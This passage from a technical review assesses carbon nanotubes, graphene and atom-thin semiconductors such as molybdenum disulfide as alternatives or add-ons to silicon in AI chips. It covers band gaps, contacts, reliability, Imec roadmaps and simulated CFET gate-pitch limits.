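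The type of memory limits the benefit too. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) accepts that memory layers above the logic reduce delay and energy, because signals travel only a few micrometres. However, these layers keep most of the usual drawbacks of non-volatile memory, so a chip would still need other kinds of memory. RRAM is slow to write and wears out after many writes. These drawbacks matter little for a finished model, whose weights rarely change, but training updates the weights constantly. The SkyWater approach therefore looks more useful for running AI models than for training them.

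### The 2026 nanotube CFET

The other recent advance is the all-nanotube CFET that a Peking University team led by Xuelei Liang reported in July 2026. At 1 volt, the team's inverter had a gain of 164, so near its switching point, a 1-millivolt change at the input changes the output by 164 millivolts, and a change of about 6 millivolts switches it almost completely. TrendForce reports that this gain is a record for CFET inverters made from nanotubes or similarly thin materials. The noise margin was 61–80% of the supply voltage. This figure presumably adds the margins for 0 and 1, because the margin for a single logic level is normally at most about half the supply.

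The team also made four kinds of logic gate and a memory cell with four transistors instead of the usual six. These results are good evidence that the circuits switch cleanly. Whether they can compete with silicon also depends on their speed and energy per operation, which TrendForce doesn't report for the logic circuits.

Silicon CFETs are much further along in development. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists stacked silicon transistors from Samsung with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, the spacing Imec expects in chips of the early 2030s. TSMC had already presented a working ring oscillator and memory cell with a gate pitch below 48 nanometres, according to the conference contents published by IEEE (2025).

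Modelling of an AI accelerator suggests that stacking transistors can save a lot of energy without a new channel material. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) compares two silicon versions of a systolic array with 1,024 multiply-accumulate units, one with stacked transistors (CFETs) and one with nanosheet transistors side by side. The CFET version was 25% smaller. Its logic cells were slower, but its shorter wires more than made up for this. At 0.56 volts it reached the same clock speed as the nanosheet version at 1 volt and used 68% less power. The saving would probably be smaller if the nanosheet version ran at a more typical supply voltage than 1 volt.

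The nanotube CFET may be used in sensors first. Silicon cannot detect light with a wavelength much above 1,100 nanometres, because each photon carries less energy than silicon's band gap. Liang's team connected a nanotube light detector directly to a CFET inverter, and the circuit responded to infrared light between 1,200 and 1,900 nanometres. A camera could use such circuits to process images within the sensor itself.

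### Replacing silicon or building on top of it?

The evidence clearly favours using nanotubes as an extra layer rather than as a replacement for silicon in the main logic layer. To replace silicon there, they would have to outperform silicon transistors with a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres, in chips with tens of billions of transistors. The Peking University processor has 3,000 transistors, and the largest CFET logic circuit reported has ten. Neither has beaten a silicon chip at the same task. An extra layer can be useful even if its transistors are slower than the best silicon ones, and SkyWater has already made one with unaligned tubes in a commercial factory.

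Other researchers are pursuing the same approach. The IEEE contents list an image-processing chip with a layer of nanotube transistors above its silicon FinFETs.

However, other materials can also do this easier job. Oxide semiconductors, such as indium oxide, can form transistors at low temperatures too. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) describes stacked indium oxide transistors on wafers as large as SkyWater's, and a four-layer accelerator design for language models. The design's system-level gains, like many of those for nanotubes, still need confirmation in larger hardware. Nanotubes have one clear advantage over oxides, because efficient CMOS logic needs both n-type and p-type transistors and good p-type oxide transistors are hard to make.

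The IEEE contents also list n-type and p-type silicon transistors made at 400 °C for use in a chip's upper layers. These weaken the argument that only a new material can be used there, although they run at 2.5 volts, which is too high for efficient logic.

Manufacturers could also avoid the temperature problem by making the layers separately and bonding them. Another paper in the IEEE contents describes work towards bonding wafers with connections 200 nanometres apart, which would give 25 million per square millimetre, almost three times DARPA's target for 3DSoC. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) describes a stack of eight layers of DRAM, the standard main memory in computers, from SAIMEMORY, Intel and their partners. The stack provides about 0.25 terabits per second per square millimetre, so one of 200 square millimetres would reach the 50 terabits per second that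 DARPA wanted. DRAM is already in mass production and tolerates constant rewriting, so bonded DRAM is more likely than nanotubes and RRAM to relieve the memory bottleneck over the next few years.

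## Why has graphene not replaced silicon in logic chips?

Charge moves through graphene very easily, but graphene has no band gap, so a transistor made from it never turns fully off. A chip with a billion ordinary graphene transistors would waste hundreds of watts while idle. Researchers can open a gap by making graphene into narrow ribbons, by applying an electric field across two layers of it, or by growing it on silicon carbide. Laboratory transistors made from ribbons or on silicon carbide have switched well enough for simple logic, but they are far from the current and density a processor needs. In AI hardware, graphene has better prospects in parts that don't have to switch off, particularly the optical links between chips.

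### Why the current never stops

Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor, electrons fill the valence band, and a full band carries no current. The conduction band above it is nearly empty, and the band gap separates the two.

In graphene the two bands touch. Close to that point, an electron's energy is

E = ± ħ × v × k

where k measures how quickly the electron's wave oscillates in space and v is about 10⁶ metres per second. The plus sign gives the conduction band and the minus sign the valence band, and they meet at k = 0. These electrons all travel at the speed v, however little energy they have, which helps to explain graphene's high mobility. *Epitaxial graphene transistors on SiC substrates* (2008) puts the mobility at around 10,000 square centimetres per volt-second, at least ten times silicon's.

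A gate can only raise or lower the boundary between filled and empty states. When this boundary is where the bands touch, graphene has the fewest mobile charges, but heat still lifts some electrons into the conduction band. If the gate voltage moves past this point, holes replace electrons as the main carriers and the current rises again. The on-current in an ordinary graphene transistor is therefore only about 5 to 10 times the off-current. NUS's *Graphene reaches ultimate electronic quality* (2025) reports that researchers in Singapore and elsewhere set new mobility records that year, but higher mobility does not solve this problem because it increases the off-current too.

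In a material with a gap, the gate can put the boundary in the middle of the gap, so that an electron needs half the gap's energy to conduct. The Boltzmann factor then gives a rough estimate of the on/off ratio:

on-current / off-current ≈ exp(E_g / 2kT)

The table applies this to a chip at room temperature with a 0.7-volt supply, assuming that each transistor passes 10 microamperes when on and that half are off at any moment.

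| On/off ratio | Band gap needed (eV) | Idle power, 1 billion transistors | Idle power, 100 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 700 W | 70,000 W |
| 100 | 0.24 | 35 W | 3,500 W |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.35 W | 35 W |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.035 W | 3.5 W |

Logic needs an on/off current ratio of at least about 10,000, and a large AI chip would benefit from a higher one. A low ratio also weakens the signals. If an inverter's off transistor has only five times the resistance of its on transistor, the output differs from its proper level by about 17% of the supply voltage.

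### Narrow ribbons

Only electron waves that fit a ribbon's width can exist in it, much as only some waves fit around a nanotube. This restriction opens a band gap roughly inversely proportional to the width. A ribbon 1 nanometre wide has a gap of about 1 to 2 electronvolts, depending on its structure, so an on/off ratio of 10,000 needs a ribbon no wider than 2 to 4 nanometres. *Emerging 2D Materials for Beyond von Neumann Computing* (2026) gives a similar range of 1 to 3 nanometres and predicts that such ribbons would still have a higher mobility than silicon.

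A ribbon's band gap depends on the number of atoms across it as well as its width. *Optimized Synthesis and Device Integration of Long 17-Atom-Wide Armchair Graphene Nanoribbons* (2025) divides armchair ribbons, named after the shape of their edges, into three families according to the remainder when that number is divided by 3. The gap falls steadily with width only within a family, so adding one atom can change it considerably even though the ribbon becomes just 0.12 nanometres wider.

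Lithography cannot cut graphene ribbons precisely enough and leaves their edges ragged. Electrons bounce back from these edges, which reduces the on-current and worsens the subthreshold swing. Chemists therefore build ribbons from molecules. For *Scaling and Statistics of Bottom-Up Synthesized Armchair Graphene Nanoribbon Transistors* (2022), Lin, Mutlu and colleagues evaporated small ring-shaped molecules onto gold and heated them to 200 °C, which linked them into chains. At 400 °C the chains fused into ribbons exactly nine atoms wide. The team then moved the ribbons onto a chip and added palladium contacts, in some devices only 7 nanometres apart.

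A typical transistor, 20 nanometres long and 500 wide, had an on/off ratio of about 1,000 and carried 3.5 microamperes at 1 volt. That is 7 microamperes per micrometre of width, about 1/190 of the 1,330 that nanotube researchers targeted for logic. Earlier work had suggested that a single ribbon in a short transistor could carry up to 20 microamperes, more than this whole device carried.

Much of the shortfall comes from the ribbons' random placement and short length. Even the longest batch averaged only 48 nanometres, so an average ribbon centred on a 20-nanometre channel has 14 nanometres under each contact. Because the ribbons lay in random positions and directions, many miss one of the contacts altogether. The nine-atom ribbons also have a calculated band gap of about 2.2 electronvolts, which makes it hard for charge to enter from a metal.

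Transistors with longer channels switched off better, with average on/off ratios of up to 10,000 and a subthreshold swing as low as 100 millivolts per decade. But in channels shorter than about 30 nanometres, the gate quickly lost control of the current. A single ribbon on this insulator has an electrostatic scaling length of only about 2 nanometres, so a channel of 8 to 10 nanometres should have been long enough. Lin, Mutlu and colleagues suspect that neighbouring ribbons shielded each other from the gate and that some ended up on top of others during the transfer.

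Ribbons can also grow directly in hexagonal boron nitride, a flat insulating crystal. *Oriented Graphene Nanoribbons Embedded in Hexagonal Boron Nitride Trenches* (2017) reports on/off ratios above 10,000 and a mobility of about 750. *Ultra-Long Homochiral Graphene Nanoribbons Grown Within h-BN Stacks for High-Performance Electronics* (2024) reports on/off ratios up to 1 million and a mobility up to 4,600, with no transfer step. These results are good evidence that a graphene transistor can switch off and keep a high mobility. But a logic chip would also need billions of nearly identical ribbons in chosen positions, which is much harder.

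In the latest work on contacts, they are part of the ribbon itself. Wang, Slicker and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis of Metal-Semiconductor Heterojunctions in Single Graphene Nanoribbons*, started with ribbons that had extra hydrogen on their edges and a gap of about 1.6 electronvolts. A voltage pulse from a microscope tip removed hydrogen for about 2 nanometres on either side, which made that stretch metallic. The ribbon changed from metal to semiconductor within about 1 nanometre, and its energy levels suggest that holes could cross the boundary easily.

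However, the ribbons were still on the gold where they had grown, so the experiment did not test the contacts in a working transistor. The method is also slow. At one pulse per second, writing two contacts for each of 100 billion transistors would take more than 6,000 years. Wang and colleagues have shown what a good contact might look like, but manufacturers would need a chemical way to make it.

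### Two layers in an electric field

Two stacked layers of graphene normally have no band gap either. An electric field perpendicular to the layers opens one by giving electrons more energy in one layer than in the other. Gates above and below can supply the field, so this method needs no narrow ribbons or precise edges.

The gap reaches only about 0.25 electronvolts, even in a very strong field. The estimate above gives an on/off ratio of about 125 for this gap, and IBM researchers measured about 100 at room temperature in 2010. A chip with 100 billion such transistors would waste thousands of watts.

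### Semiconducting graphene on silicon carbide

In January 2024, Zhao, Ji and colleagues at Tianjin University and the Georgia Institute of Technology reported a form of graphene with both a useful band gap and high mobility (*Ultrahigh-mobility semiconducting epitaxial graphene on silicon carbide*). They grew it by heating silicon carbide until silicon atoms evaporated from the surface. The remaining carbon atoms form a graphene lattice, and the first layer, known as the buffer layer, stays attached to the crystal.

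That attachment creates the gap. *Site-Specific Orbital Symmetry Breaking in Epitaxial Graphene on Silicon Carbide* (Paidi, Joly and colleagues, 2026) used electron microscopy and simulations to show that about a quarter of the layer's carbon atoms bond to silicon atoms underneath. In ordinary graphene, each carbon atom contributes one electron that can move across the whole sheet. The bonded atoms use that electron for the bond, which interrupts the network that the other electrons move through.

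Researchers had known about the buffer layer for decades, but it bonded so irregularly to the crystal that its mobility was only about 1 square centimetre per volt-second. Zhao and colleagues placed two small silicon carbide chips face to face and heated them to about 1,600 °C. Silicon vapour could not easily escape from the narrow space between them, so the layer formed under stable conditions and was much more regular. It had a band gap of 0.6 electronvolts and a mobility of up to 5,500 square centimetres per volt-second.

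The team described this as ten times silicon's mobility, and Physics World's *Graphene based semiconductor has a useful bandgap and high electron mobility* repeats the comparison. It is fair for holes, which carried the current in these samples and have a mobility of about 450 in pure silicon. Electrons in pure silicon reach about 1,400, which reduces the advantage to a factor of four.

More importantly, the high-mobility samples were strips with no gate, typically 300 micrometres long, rather than transistors. Oxygen on their surface supplied the holes. When the team built a transistor with an aluminium oxide insulator and a top gate, its mobility was 250 times lower, at only 22.

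That transistor had an on/off ratio of about 10,000, but its on-current was only 15 nanoamperes at 1 volt. At that current, charging a 1-femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) load to 0.7 volts takes 47 nanoseconds, compared with 0.07 nanoseconds at 10 microamperes. Its subthreshold swing was 155 millivolts per decade. The paper also gives an on/off ratio of 1 million and a swing of 60 millivolts per decade, but these are predictions that assume an ideal insulator and a mobility of 4,000 cm²/V·s.

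Zhao and colleagues blame the insulator and the contacts. Improving both would help, but the band gap is harder to change. High-performance nanotube logic at 0.5 volts needs a gap of at least 0.58 electronvolts to limit leakage. If graphene logic has a similar requirement, a gap of 0.6 electronvolts leaves almost no margin.

Andrea Ferrari of the University of Cambridge raised a more basic objection in Chemistry World, that the band gap exists only because the graphene bonds to silicon carbide. Graphene peeled off the crystal would mostly lose the gap, and silicon carbide does not combine directly with silicon chips. Walt de Heer, one of the team's leaders, replied that manufacturers could leave the graphene on the silicon carbide and lay a very thin film of silicon on top.

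De Heer's proposal would avoid the peeling, but a factory would still have to start with silicon carbide wafers. *High-quality hexagonal boron nitride selectively grown on patterned epigraphene by MOVPE* (2024) gives 200 millimetres as the largest commercial size. A wafer that size has less than half the area of the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced silicon. The semiconducting graphene has been grown on chips of only 3.5 by 4.5 millimetres, and it covered about 80% of the one chip the team shows in full. Manufacturers also could not grow it on top of a finished silicon chip, because the chip's wiring tolerates only about 400 °C.

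Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed to understand the material. Radtke and Lazzeri (2025) calculated how the layer vibrates, and *SpectraFormer* (2026) presents a machine-learning tool for recognising it in optical measurements. In October 2026, Paidi and colleagues wrote that its structure was still not fully understood, and called this a fundamental obstacle to industrial use. The boron nitride work is more directly relevant to transistors because it provides an insulator that grows directly on graphene with a flat, clean boundary. Such an insulator might preserve much more of the mobility, but confirming this would require building and testing a new transistor.

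### Manufacturing and ageing

Much of the graphene in experimental devices grows on copper foil and then has to be moved to a chip. Every step of the transfer can damage the film or leave residue. *Reliability of Graphene FETs* describes one common procedure. The researchers coated the graphene with a polymer, dissolved the copper, picked up the floating film with a wafer and rinsed it in water and acid. They then placed it on the chip and removed the polymer with chloroform.

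Contamination during the transfer can make a transistor much less stable. *Review-Hysteresis in Carbon Nano-Structure Field Effect Transistor* lists results for graphene coated with 40 nanometres of aluminium oxide. Transistors coated after the transfer had about 5 volts of hysteresis, compared with about 0.8 volts when the coating was applied first and protected the graphene during the transfer.

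Growing graphene where it will be used avoids the transfer. The British company Paragraf has made graphene transistors directly on a 6-inch silicon wafer, according to Electronics360's *Paragraf produces first 6 inch graphene wafer*. Researchers can also peel a whole layer from silicon carbide in a single step, and *Wafer-scale single-crystalline graphene transferred from SiC exhibiting Landau quantization* (2026) reports that the result is one continuous crystal without thicker patches. These advances are useful for sensors and optics, but they do not give graphene a band gap. Other laboratories may also struggle to repeat them, since researchers often cannot reproduce work on graphene and similar materials, according to Peplow's *These graphene experts are trying to close the reproducibility gap* (2026).

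Graphene's surface is as inert as a nanotube's, so an insulator needs an added layer to grow on. The transistors in the reliability study used a thin layer of oxidised aluminium, with 20 nanometres of aluminium oxide above it. The whole insulator was electrically equivalent to about 11 nanometres of silicon dioxide, compared with about 0.8 nanometres in a modern silicon transistor.

Metal on the flat surface also makes a poor contact, because graphene has no free bonds there. *Hexagonal boron nitride/bilayer graphene moiré superlattices in the Dirac-material family* (2025) instead describes enclosing the graphene in boron nitride, etching through the stack and attaching metal to the exposed edge. *Advances in electrical contacts to single crystals of emerging materials* (2026) traces this design to 2010 and reports remarkably low resistance. Contacts are therefore a much smaller problem for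 wide sheets of graphene than for ribbons.

Like nanotube transistors, graphene transistors suffer from bias temperature instability. They also suffer from hot-carrier degradation, in which a high drain voltage gives charges enough energy to create new traps or fill existing ones. Because graphene transistors never turn off, they have no clear threshold voltage, so the reliability study tracked the gate voltage at which the current was lowest.

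The study found considerably more traps than in silicon, but the shifts from bias temperature instability developed and recovered similarly, so engineers can use existing models. Hot carriers changed the mobility as well as the amount of trapped charge. Baking the transistors at 300 °C reversed most of the damage, but this can't be done to a chip in a server. The tests are fairly old and used channels 1 to 4 micrometres long, so they are weak evidence of how a 12-nanometre graphene transistor would age.

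### Uses that need no band gap

Optical links are the most promising use of graphene in AI hardware. Data centres send much of their data between machines as light, and a modulator encodes the data by varying how much light gets through. Graphene's lack of a band gap is an advantage here, because it lets graphene absorb light of almost any wavelength. When graphene absorbs light, an electron jumps from a filled state to an empty one at higher energy. If a gate voltage has already filled the higher state, the electron cannot make the jump and the light passes through.

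*A 25 GBd co-integration demonstration of wafer-scale graphene modulator and BiCMOS driver* (2026) describes a graphene modulator made on a 300-millimetre pilot line and connected to its own driver chip. The use of full-size wafers is encouraging. Together, the modulator and driver handled 25 billion symbols per second, while the fastest commercial links send about 100 billion. To compete, graphene modulators would have to become about four times faster or use less energy at a lower speed. A better modulator could reduce the energy used for communication between chips, but it would not make the arithmetic inside them more efficient.

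Graphene could also replace copper in the narrowest wires, but the likely gain is modest. The resistance of a thin conductor is given per square, because a square of any size has the same resistance. The best of Zhao and colleagues' sheets had about 125 ohms per square. A copper wire 11 nanometres wide and 22 tall has about 3 ohms per square, assuming that its narrowness quadruples its resistivity. A graphene stack of the same height would contain about 65 layers and have about 40% less resistance, but only if every layer were as good as the best single sheet. This estimate also leaves out the resistance added by electrons scattering off the edges of such a narrow strip.

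Graphene may be more practical as a lining for copper wires. A usual lining 2 nanometres thick on each side of an 11-nanometre wire leaves only 7 nanometres for copper. Two layers of graphene on each side would leave 9.6 nanometres and reduce the resistance by about a quarter, provided the graphene blocked the spread of copper as well as the usual lining does. This is difficult because good graphene usually grows at around 1,000 °C. Lower resistance would speed up signals and reduce the voltage lost in power wires, but it would save little switching energy.

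Graphene's thinness limits its use as a heat spreader. A free sheet conducts heat several times better than copper at the same thickness, but a copper film 1 micrometre thick carries about 400 times as much heat as a single layer of graphene. Contact with another material can also change how the heat travels. Radtke and Lazzeri found that in the buffer layer on silicon carbide, the vibrations that carry heat spread completely into the crystal below. Thicker stacks of graphene carry more heat, but mainly sideways, so they could even out hot spots but would do less for the main problem in a stacked AI chip, which is getting heat out through the layers.

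Radio-frequency amplifiers can tolerate a large leakage current because they stay on while they work, as *Epitaxial graphene transistors on SiC substrates* pointed out in 2008. Graphene's lack of a band gap still causes some trouble, because an amplifier works best when its current stops rising with the drain voltage. In graphene, the current can start to rise again as the second type of charge enters the channel. AI accelerators use digital logic and memory, so even an excellent graphene amplifier would add very little to AI compute.

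## Why do chipmakers favour other atom-thin semiconductors?

Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide form sheets about 0.7 nanometres thick and, unlike graphene, have a band gap. They come as flat films, so a factory can shape them much as it shapes silicon, and it doesn't have to remove metallic tubes as it does with carbon nanotubes. In June 2026, Imec, TSMC and ASML (the Dutch maker of lithography machines) presented n-type and p-type transistors made from such sheets, with gates spaced almost as closely as in today's best chips. These transistors still carry less current than silicon ones, and Imec does not expect atom-thin channels in logic chips before about 2041. Imec researchers found in July that the new channels would not let manufacturers place gates closer together than silicon does, which removes much of the reason to switch.

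### Sheets with a natural band gap

Each sheet has a layer of molybdenum or tungsten atoms between two layers of sulfur or selenium atoms. All the strong bonds lie within the sheet, so its surfaces are smooth and its thickness is uniform. A silicon sheet this thin would lose most of its mobility because its surfaces are uneven. The band gap is about 1.8 electronvolts in a single sheet of molybdenum disulfide and 1.6 in tungsten diselenide, compared with 1.1 in silicon, so very little current leaks when the transistor is off.

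Manufacturers would also avoid the two hardest steps in making nanotube chips, which are sorting the tubes and lining them up. Sorting is unnecessary because the stable form of these crystals is always a semiconductor. Nothing has to be lined up because the film covers the surface and lithography sets each channel's position and width. The film is continuous, so a transistor can't lose current to a missing tube.

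One disadvantage of these materials is that CMOS logic made from them needs two different crystals on the same wafer. Molybdenum disulfide makes good n-type transistors, and tungsten diselenide is the leading choice for p-type ones, whereas carbon nanotubes can be used for both.

### Slower electrons that tunnel less

Electrons in molybdenum disulfide have an effective mass of about 0.5 times that of a free electron, compared with 0.19 in the silicon example used earlier. Heavier electrons move more slowly. In the simplest theory, they enter the channel at an average speed of

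v = √(2kT / πm*)

At room temperature this gives 1.2 × 10⁷ centimetres per second for silicon and 0.8 × 10⁷ for molybdenum disulfide. Nanotubes reach about 4 × 10⁷. The loss of current is smaller than these speeds suggest, because a material with heavier electrons has more states for them to occupy, so the gate can draw in more charge at the same voltage.

The extra mass helps when the channel is very short, because heavier electrons tunnel less. With the same 0.5-electronvolt barrier as before, the exponent in the tunnelling formula is −5.1 per nanometre for molybdenum disulfide, compared with −3.16 for silicon. The probability of tunnelling through a 5-nanometre channel is therefore 8 × 10⁻¹², compared with 1 × 10⁻⁷ in silicon. For a typical nanotube of the same length, the model described earlier gives at least 5 × 10⁻³. By these estimates, tunnelling exceeds thermal leakage when the channel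 is shorter than about 4 nanometres in molybdenum disulfide, or about 6 nanometres in silicon.

More detailed simulations support this. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, simulated transistors with a 0.6-volt supply and a very thin gate insulator. A single sheet of molybdenum disulfide still delivered the current that logic needs with a gate about 4 nanometres long, whereas a silicon sheet 4.5 nanometres thick needed a gate of at least about 12 nanometres. Much of silicon's disadvantage here comes from its thickness. Thinner silicon allows gates shorter than 12 nanometres, and Intel has used it to make working transistors with 6-nanometre gates, but it has lower mobility.

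### The June 2026 result

Most earlier laboratory transistors of this kind had short channels but large contacts. The large contacts kept the contact resistance low but made the device far too big for a modern chip. Transistors made on 300-millimetre wafers were larger still. The new ones have a contacted gate pitch of 50 nanometres and channels as short as 28, according to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026), which leaves about 22 nanometres for each contact. This spacing is realistic, since TSMC's 5-nanometre generation has a pitch of 51 nanometres.

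The team built the transistors in reverse order. They etched trenches and filled them with tungsten to serve as contacts, then laid the crystal on top, and finally added the insulator and the gate. Depositing contact metal onto such a thin crystal can easily damage it, and this order avoids that step.

In 94% of the transistors, the highest current was more than 100,000 times the lowest. Both the n-type and p-type transistors turned off at zero gate voltage, as CMOS circuits require. The p-type transistors made from tungsten diselenide performed almost as well as the best laboratory ones, which matters because p-type transistors had long been the weaker type.

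A logic chip would need far better yields. If failures were independent, only 78% of four-transistor logic gates would work. The insulator is electrically equivalent to about 2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, compared with 0.8 in a modern silicon transistor, so the transistor's gate draws in less charge per volt. The team reported matched threshold voltages for channels 650 nanometres wide, more than ten times the width of a modern nanosheet.

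James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, emphasises that the team used standard production tools. The team did use them for patterning, but the supply of crystal is less advanced. In their VLSI Symposium abstract, the researchers say they transferred the two materials onto the 300-millimetre wafer as individual dies or small wafers, and they call the result "quasi-CMOS". A factory would need good crystal across the whole wafer.

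### How does the current compare with silicon?

The announcement gives no figure for drive current. The best available comparison comes from Xi and colleagues, who included the June transistors in a benchmark. They adjusted each transistor's curve to a leakage of 5 nanoamperes per micrometre, then compared the currents at a gate voltage 0.6 volts higher. The atom-thin transistors made in factories carried less current than the best laboratory ones, which carried less than Imec's silicon nanosheets.

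The main cause is a subthreshold swing that gets worse once the current exceeds about 10 nanoamperes per micrometre, so the current rises too slowly as the transistor turns on. Traps, poor contacts and small variations in the crystal's energy levels could all contribute. Factories can also use only a few contact metals, such as titanium, tungsten and ruthenium, which engineers chose for silicon. Molybdenum disulfide transistors with yttrium contacts have done much better in the laboratory, but Xi and colleagues note that nobody has repeated the result.

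According to the titles of two cited papers, a molybdenum disulfide transistor with the gate all around its channel carried 410 microamperes per micrometre at 1 volt in 2022, and a later design with stacked sheets reached about 451 in 2024. Both currents are about a third of the 1,330 that nanotube researchers took as their target for logic.

However, the comparison is a little unfair to the new materials, because Xi and colleagues expect them to outperform silicon only with gates shorter than about 20 nanometres. At 28 nanometres, even a perfect device would be no better than silicon. The June result is good evidence that a factory can make these transistors at a useful size, but the advantage predicted for shorter gates has not yet been tested in factory-made transistors.

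Intel is also working on the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details progress on fabbing 2D transistors a few atoms thick* reports that Intel and Imec have developed contacts and gate stacks suitable for 300-millimetre factories. Two of the three leading chipmakers are therefore investing in these materials, although TSMC is still studying nanotubes as well.

### When does Imec expect atom-thin channels?

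Reports of Imec's plans give dates between 2041 and 2046. They differ because they describe two versions of the roadmap and, in the case of 2046, a later generation. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the version Imec presented in May 2026, in which the A2 generation arrives around 2041. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, describes an earlier version with later dates:

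| Generation | Earlier roadmap | May 2026 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| A7 | 2034 | 2033 |
| A5 | 2036–2037 | 2035–2036 |
| A3 | 2040 | 2038 |
| A2, the first with atom-thin channels | 2043 | About 2041 |
| The generation after A2 | 2046 | Not included |

The figure to use is therefore 2041, though chips may go on sale later. Mujtaba notes that the years in the earlier roadmap mark the end of development, not the start of production, and the same may be true of the newer one. Xi and colleagues add that manufacturers will adopt atom-thin channels, if at all, only after they have taken silicon CFETs as far as they can.

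In November 2026, Imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said silicon CFETs would not be truly commercial until the 0.5-nanometre generation in 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). That is three years later than Imec had suggested in the middle of the year. The timing of the generations may not have changed, because the May roadmap already put the 0.5-nanometre generation, A5, in 2035–2036. But chipmakers who start making silicon CFETs in 2036 will want to use them for several generations, which makes an early move to another material less likely.

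### Why thinner channels may not make denser chips

The main argument for a new channel material has three steps. A thinner channel allows a shorter gate, a shorter gate allows a smaller gate pitch, and a smaller pitch puts more transistors on the chip. The July study by Xi and colleagues casts doubt on the second step. They worked out how closely manufacturers could place the gates of a CFET at the A2 generation, first with silicon channels and then with atom-thin ones. The answer was the same for both:

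10 (gate) + 2 × 5 (spacers) + 16 (contact) = 36 nanometres

The contact is 16 nanometres wide in both silicon and atom-thin transistors, for different reasons. In a silicon transistor, manufacturers lower the contact resistance by growing heavily doped silicon on the ends of the channel, which becomes difficult in a space narrower than 16 nanometres. They cannot easily grow such material on an atom-thin sheet, so they have to put metal directly on it. The trench for the metal has to be at least 10 nanometres wide, because a narrower one is too hard to etch to the required depth. The sheet also has to stick out about 3 nanometres into the contact from each side to give the metal enough surface to touch, which brings the total to 16 nanometres.

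The gate has a similar limit. Molybdenum disulfide might work with a 4-nanometre gate, but Xi and colleagues allow 8 nanometres for the gate metal and 2 for the insulator on its side walls. If manufacturers could build a 4-nanometre gate without changing anything else, the pitch would fall by 17%, to 30 nanometres. However, Xi and colleagues consider further shrinking of the gate, spacers and contacts equally plausible for silicon.

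These limits come from the parts around the channel, so they would also affect other thin materials. The most ambitious projection for nanotubes is based on a gate pitch of 35 nanometres, almost the same as this minimum for silicon. A nanotube chip would then hold hardly any more transistors than a silicon one, so its advantage would have to come from speed or energy use.

### Would the chips be faster or more efficient?

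Xi and colleagues also simulated circuits with atom-thin channels. Their A2 cell measures 36 by 42 nanometres, which would make logic about 4.2 times as dense as in Imec's N2. The target was to run as fast as N2 while heat per unit area rose by only 8% per generation, or about 59% over six generations. Meeting it would cut the energy of each switching event by about 62%. That is about 6% a year from 2025 to 2041, so even fully meeting the target would only continue the slow progress expected from silicon in the 2030s.

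The simplest design reached less than half the target speed, mainly because its channel was so narrow. Of the cell's 42 nanometres, 14 separate the gates of neighbouring transistors, and the gate has to extend past the channel by 9 nanometres on one side and 12 on the other. That leaves 7 nanometres for the channel. The team then tried three ways to make it wider:

| Design | Channel width (nm) | Total capacitance relative to the channel's | Speed relative to target |
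|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest CFET | 7 | About 6 times | Less than 50% |
| Gates cut separately in each layer | 13 | About 4 times | 70–80% |
| Insulating wall added on one side | 17 | About 3 times | Roughly 80% |
| Contacts only at the sheet's edge | 25 | 2–2.5 times | About 90% |

The speeds assume a contact resistance of 42 ohm-micrometres, the best laboratory value Xi and colleagues found. At a current of 1 milliampere per micrometre, two such contacts use up 84 millivolts, or 12% of a 0.7-volt supply. The widest design met the target only at a resistance of 10 ohm-micrometres or less. That design may also be impossible to manufacture, because the sheet doesn't stick out into the contacts.

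Parasitic capacitance is the other obstacle. In the simplest design, the channel accounts for a sixth of the capacitance, and the rest comes from the gate's surroundings and local wiring. Even a channel with no capacitance would therefore reduce switching energy by only about 17% at the same voltage. A better channel could also save energy by carrying enough current at a lower voltage, but in these simulations the contacts prevented that.

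The results are probably optimistic, since the simulated crystals had no defects and the test circuit had no long wires. The study is also more credible because it comes from an institute with a strong interest in the technology. Tom Schram, who presented the June transistors, co-wrote the study.

Xi and colleagues argue that atom-thin channels perform well in themselves, but that the usual CFET, with gates wrapped all around its channels, suits silicon better. They call for new kinds of CFET designed for atom-thin materials. Wrapping the gate around a thick channel helps, but a single atom-thin sheet gains hardly any benefit over having gates above and below it. A design without full wrapping might have less parasitic capacitance. The researchers suggest several possible designs but have not yet shown one that meets the target.

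The new materials may still have an advantage over silicon at the same pitch. With a 10-nanometre gate, silicon has to be thinned to about 3 nanometres, where its mobility begins to fall. An atom-thin sheet would keep good gate control without that loss. This is a much weaker case than a large increase in density, because Xi and colleagues did not simulate silicon circuits for comparison, and contact resistance could easily cancel the benefit.

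### From flat transistors to stacked ones

The June transistors are flat, with one gate above the channel. A CFET would need several atom-thin sheets suspended one above another. Manufacturers would have to etch away temporary layers between the sheets, as they do with silicon nanosheets. A silicon sheet is about 5 nanometres thick at that point, and the silicon grown on its ends helps hold it in place. An atom-thin sheet with its protective coatings is about 3 nanometres thick, and only the spacers support it. If manufacturers etch with a liquid, surface tension can tear the sheet as the liquid dries.

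The stacked layers also bond weakly, so they can peel apart during polishing. As with nanotubes, an insulator doesn't grow evenly on the inert surface without a seed layer, which adds thickness. So far, transistors with gates all around an atom-thin channel have performed worse than flat ones.

Atom-thin transistors might be simpler to stack because the wafer would need flipping only once, rather than twice as in the equivalent silicon process. Silicon transistors need heating above 800 °C to make their gate insulators reliable, which would damage any copper wiring already on the wafer. Atom-thin transistors could stay at 400 °C or below, so a manufacturer could finish the wiring on one side before flipping the wafer and building the second layer of transistors. However, Xi and colleagues assume that the insulator will be reliable without the high-temperature step, and the threshold drift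 in nanotube transistors is a reason for caution.

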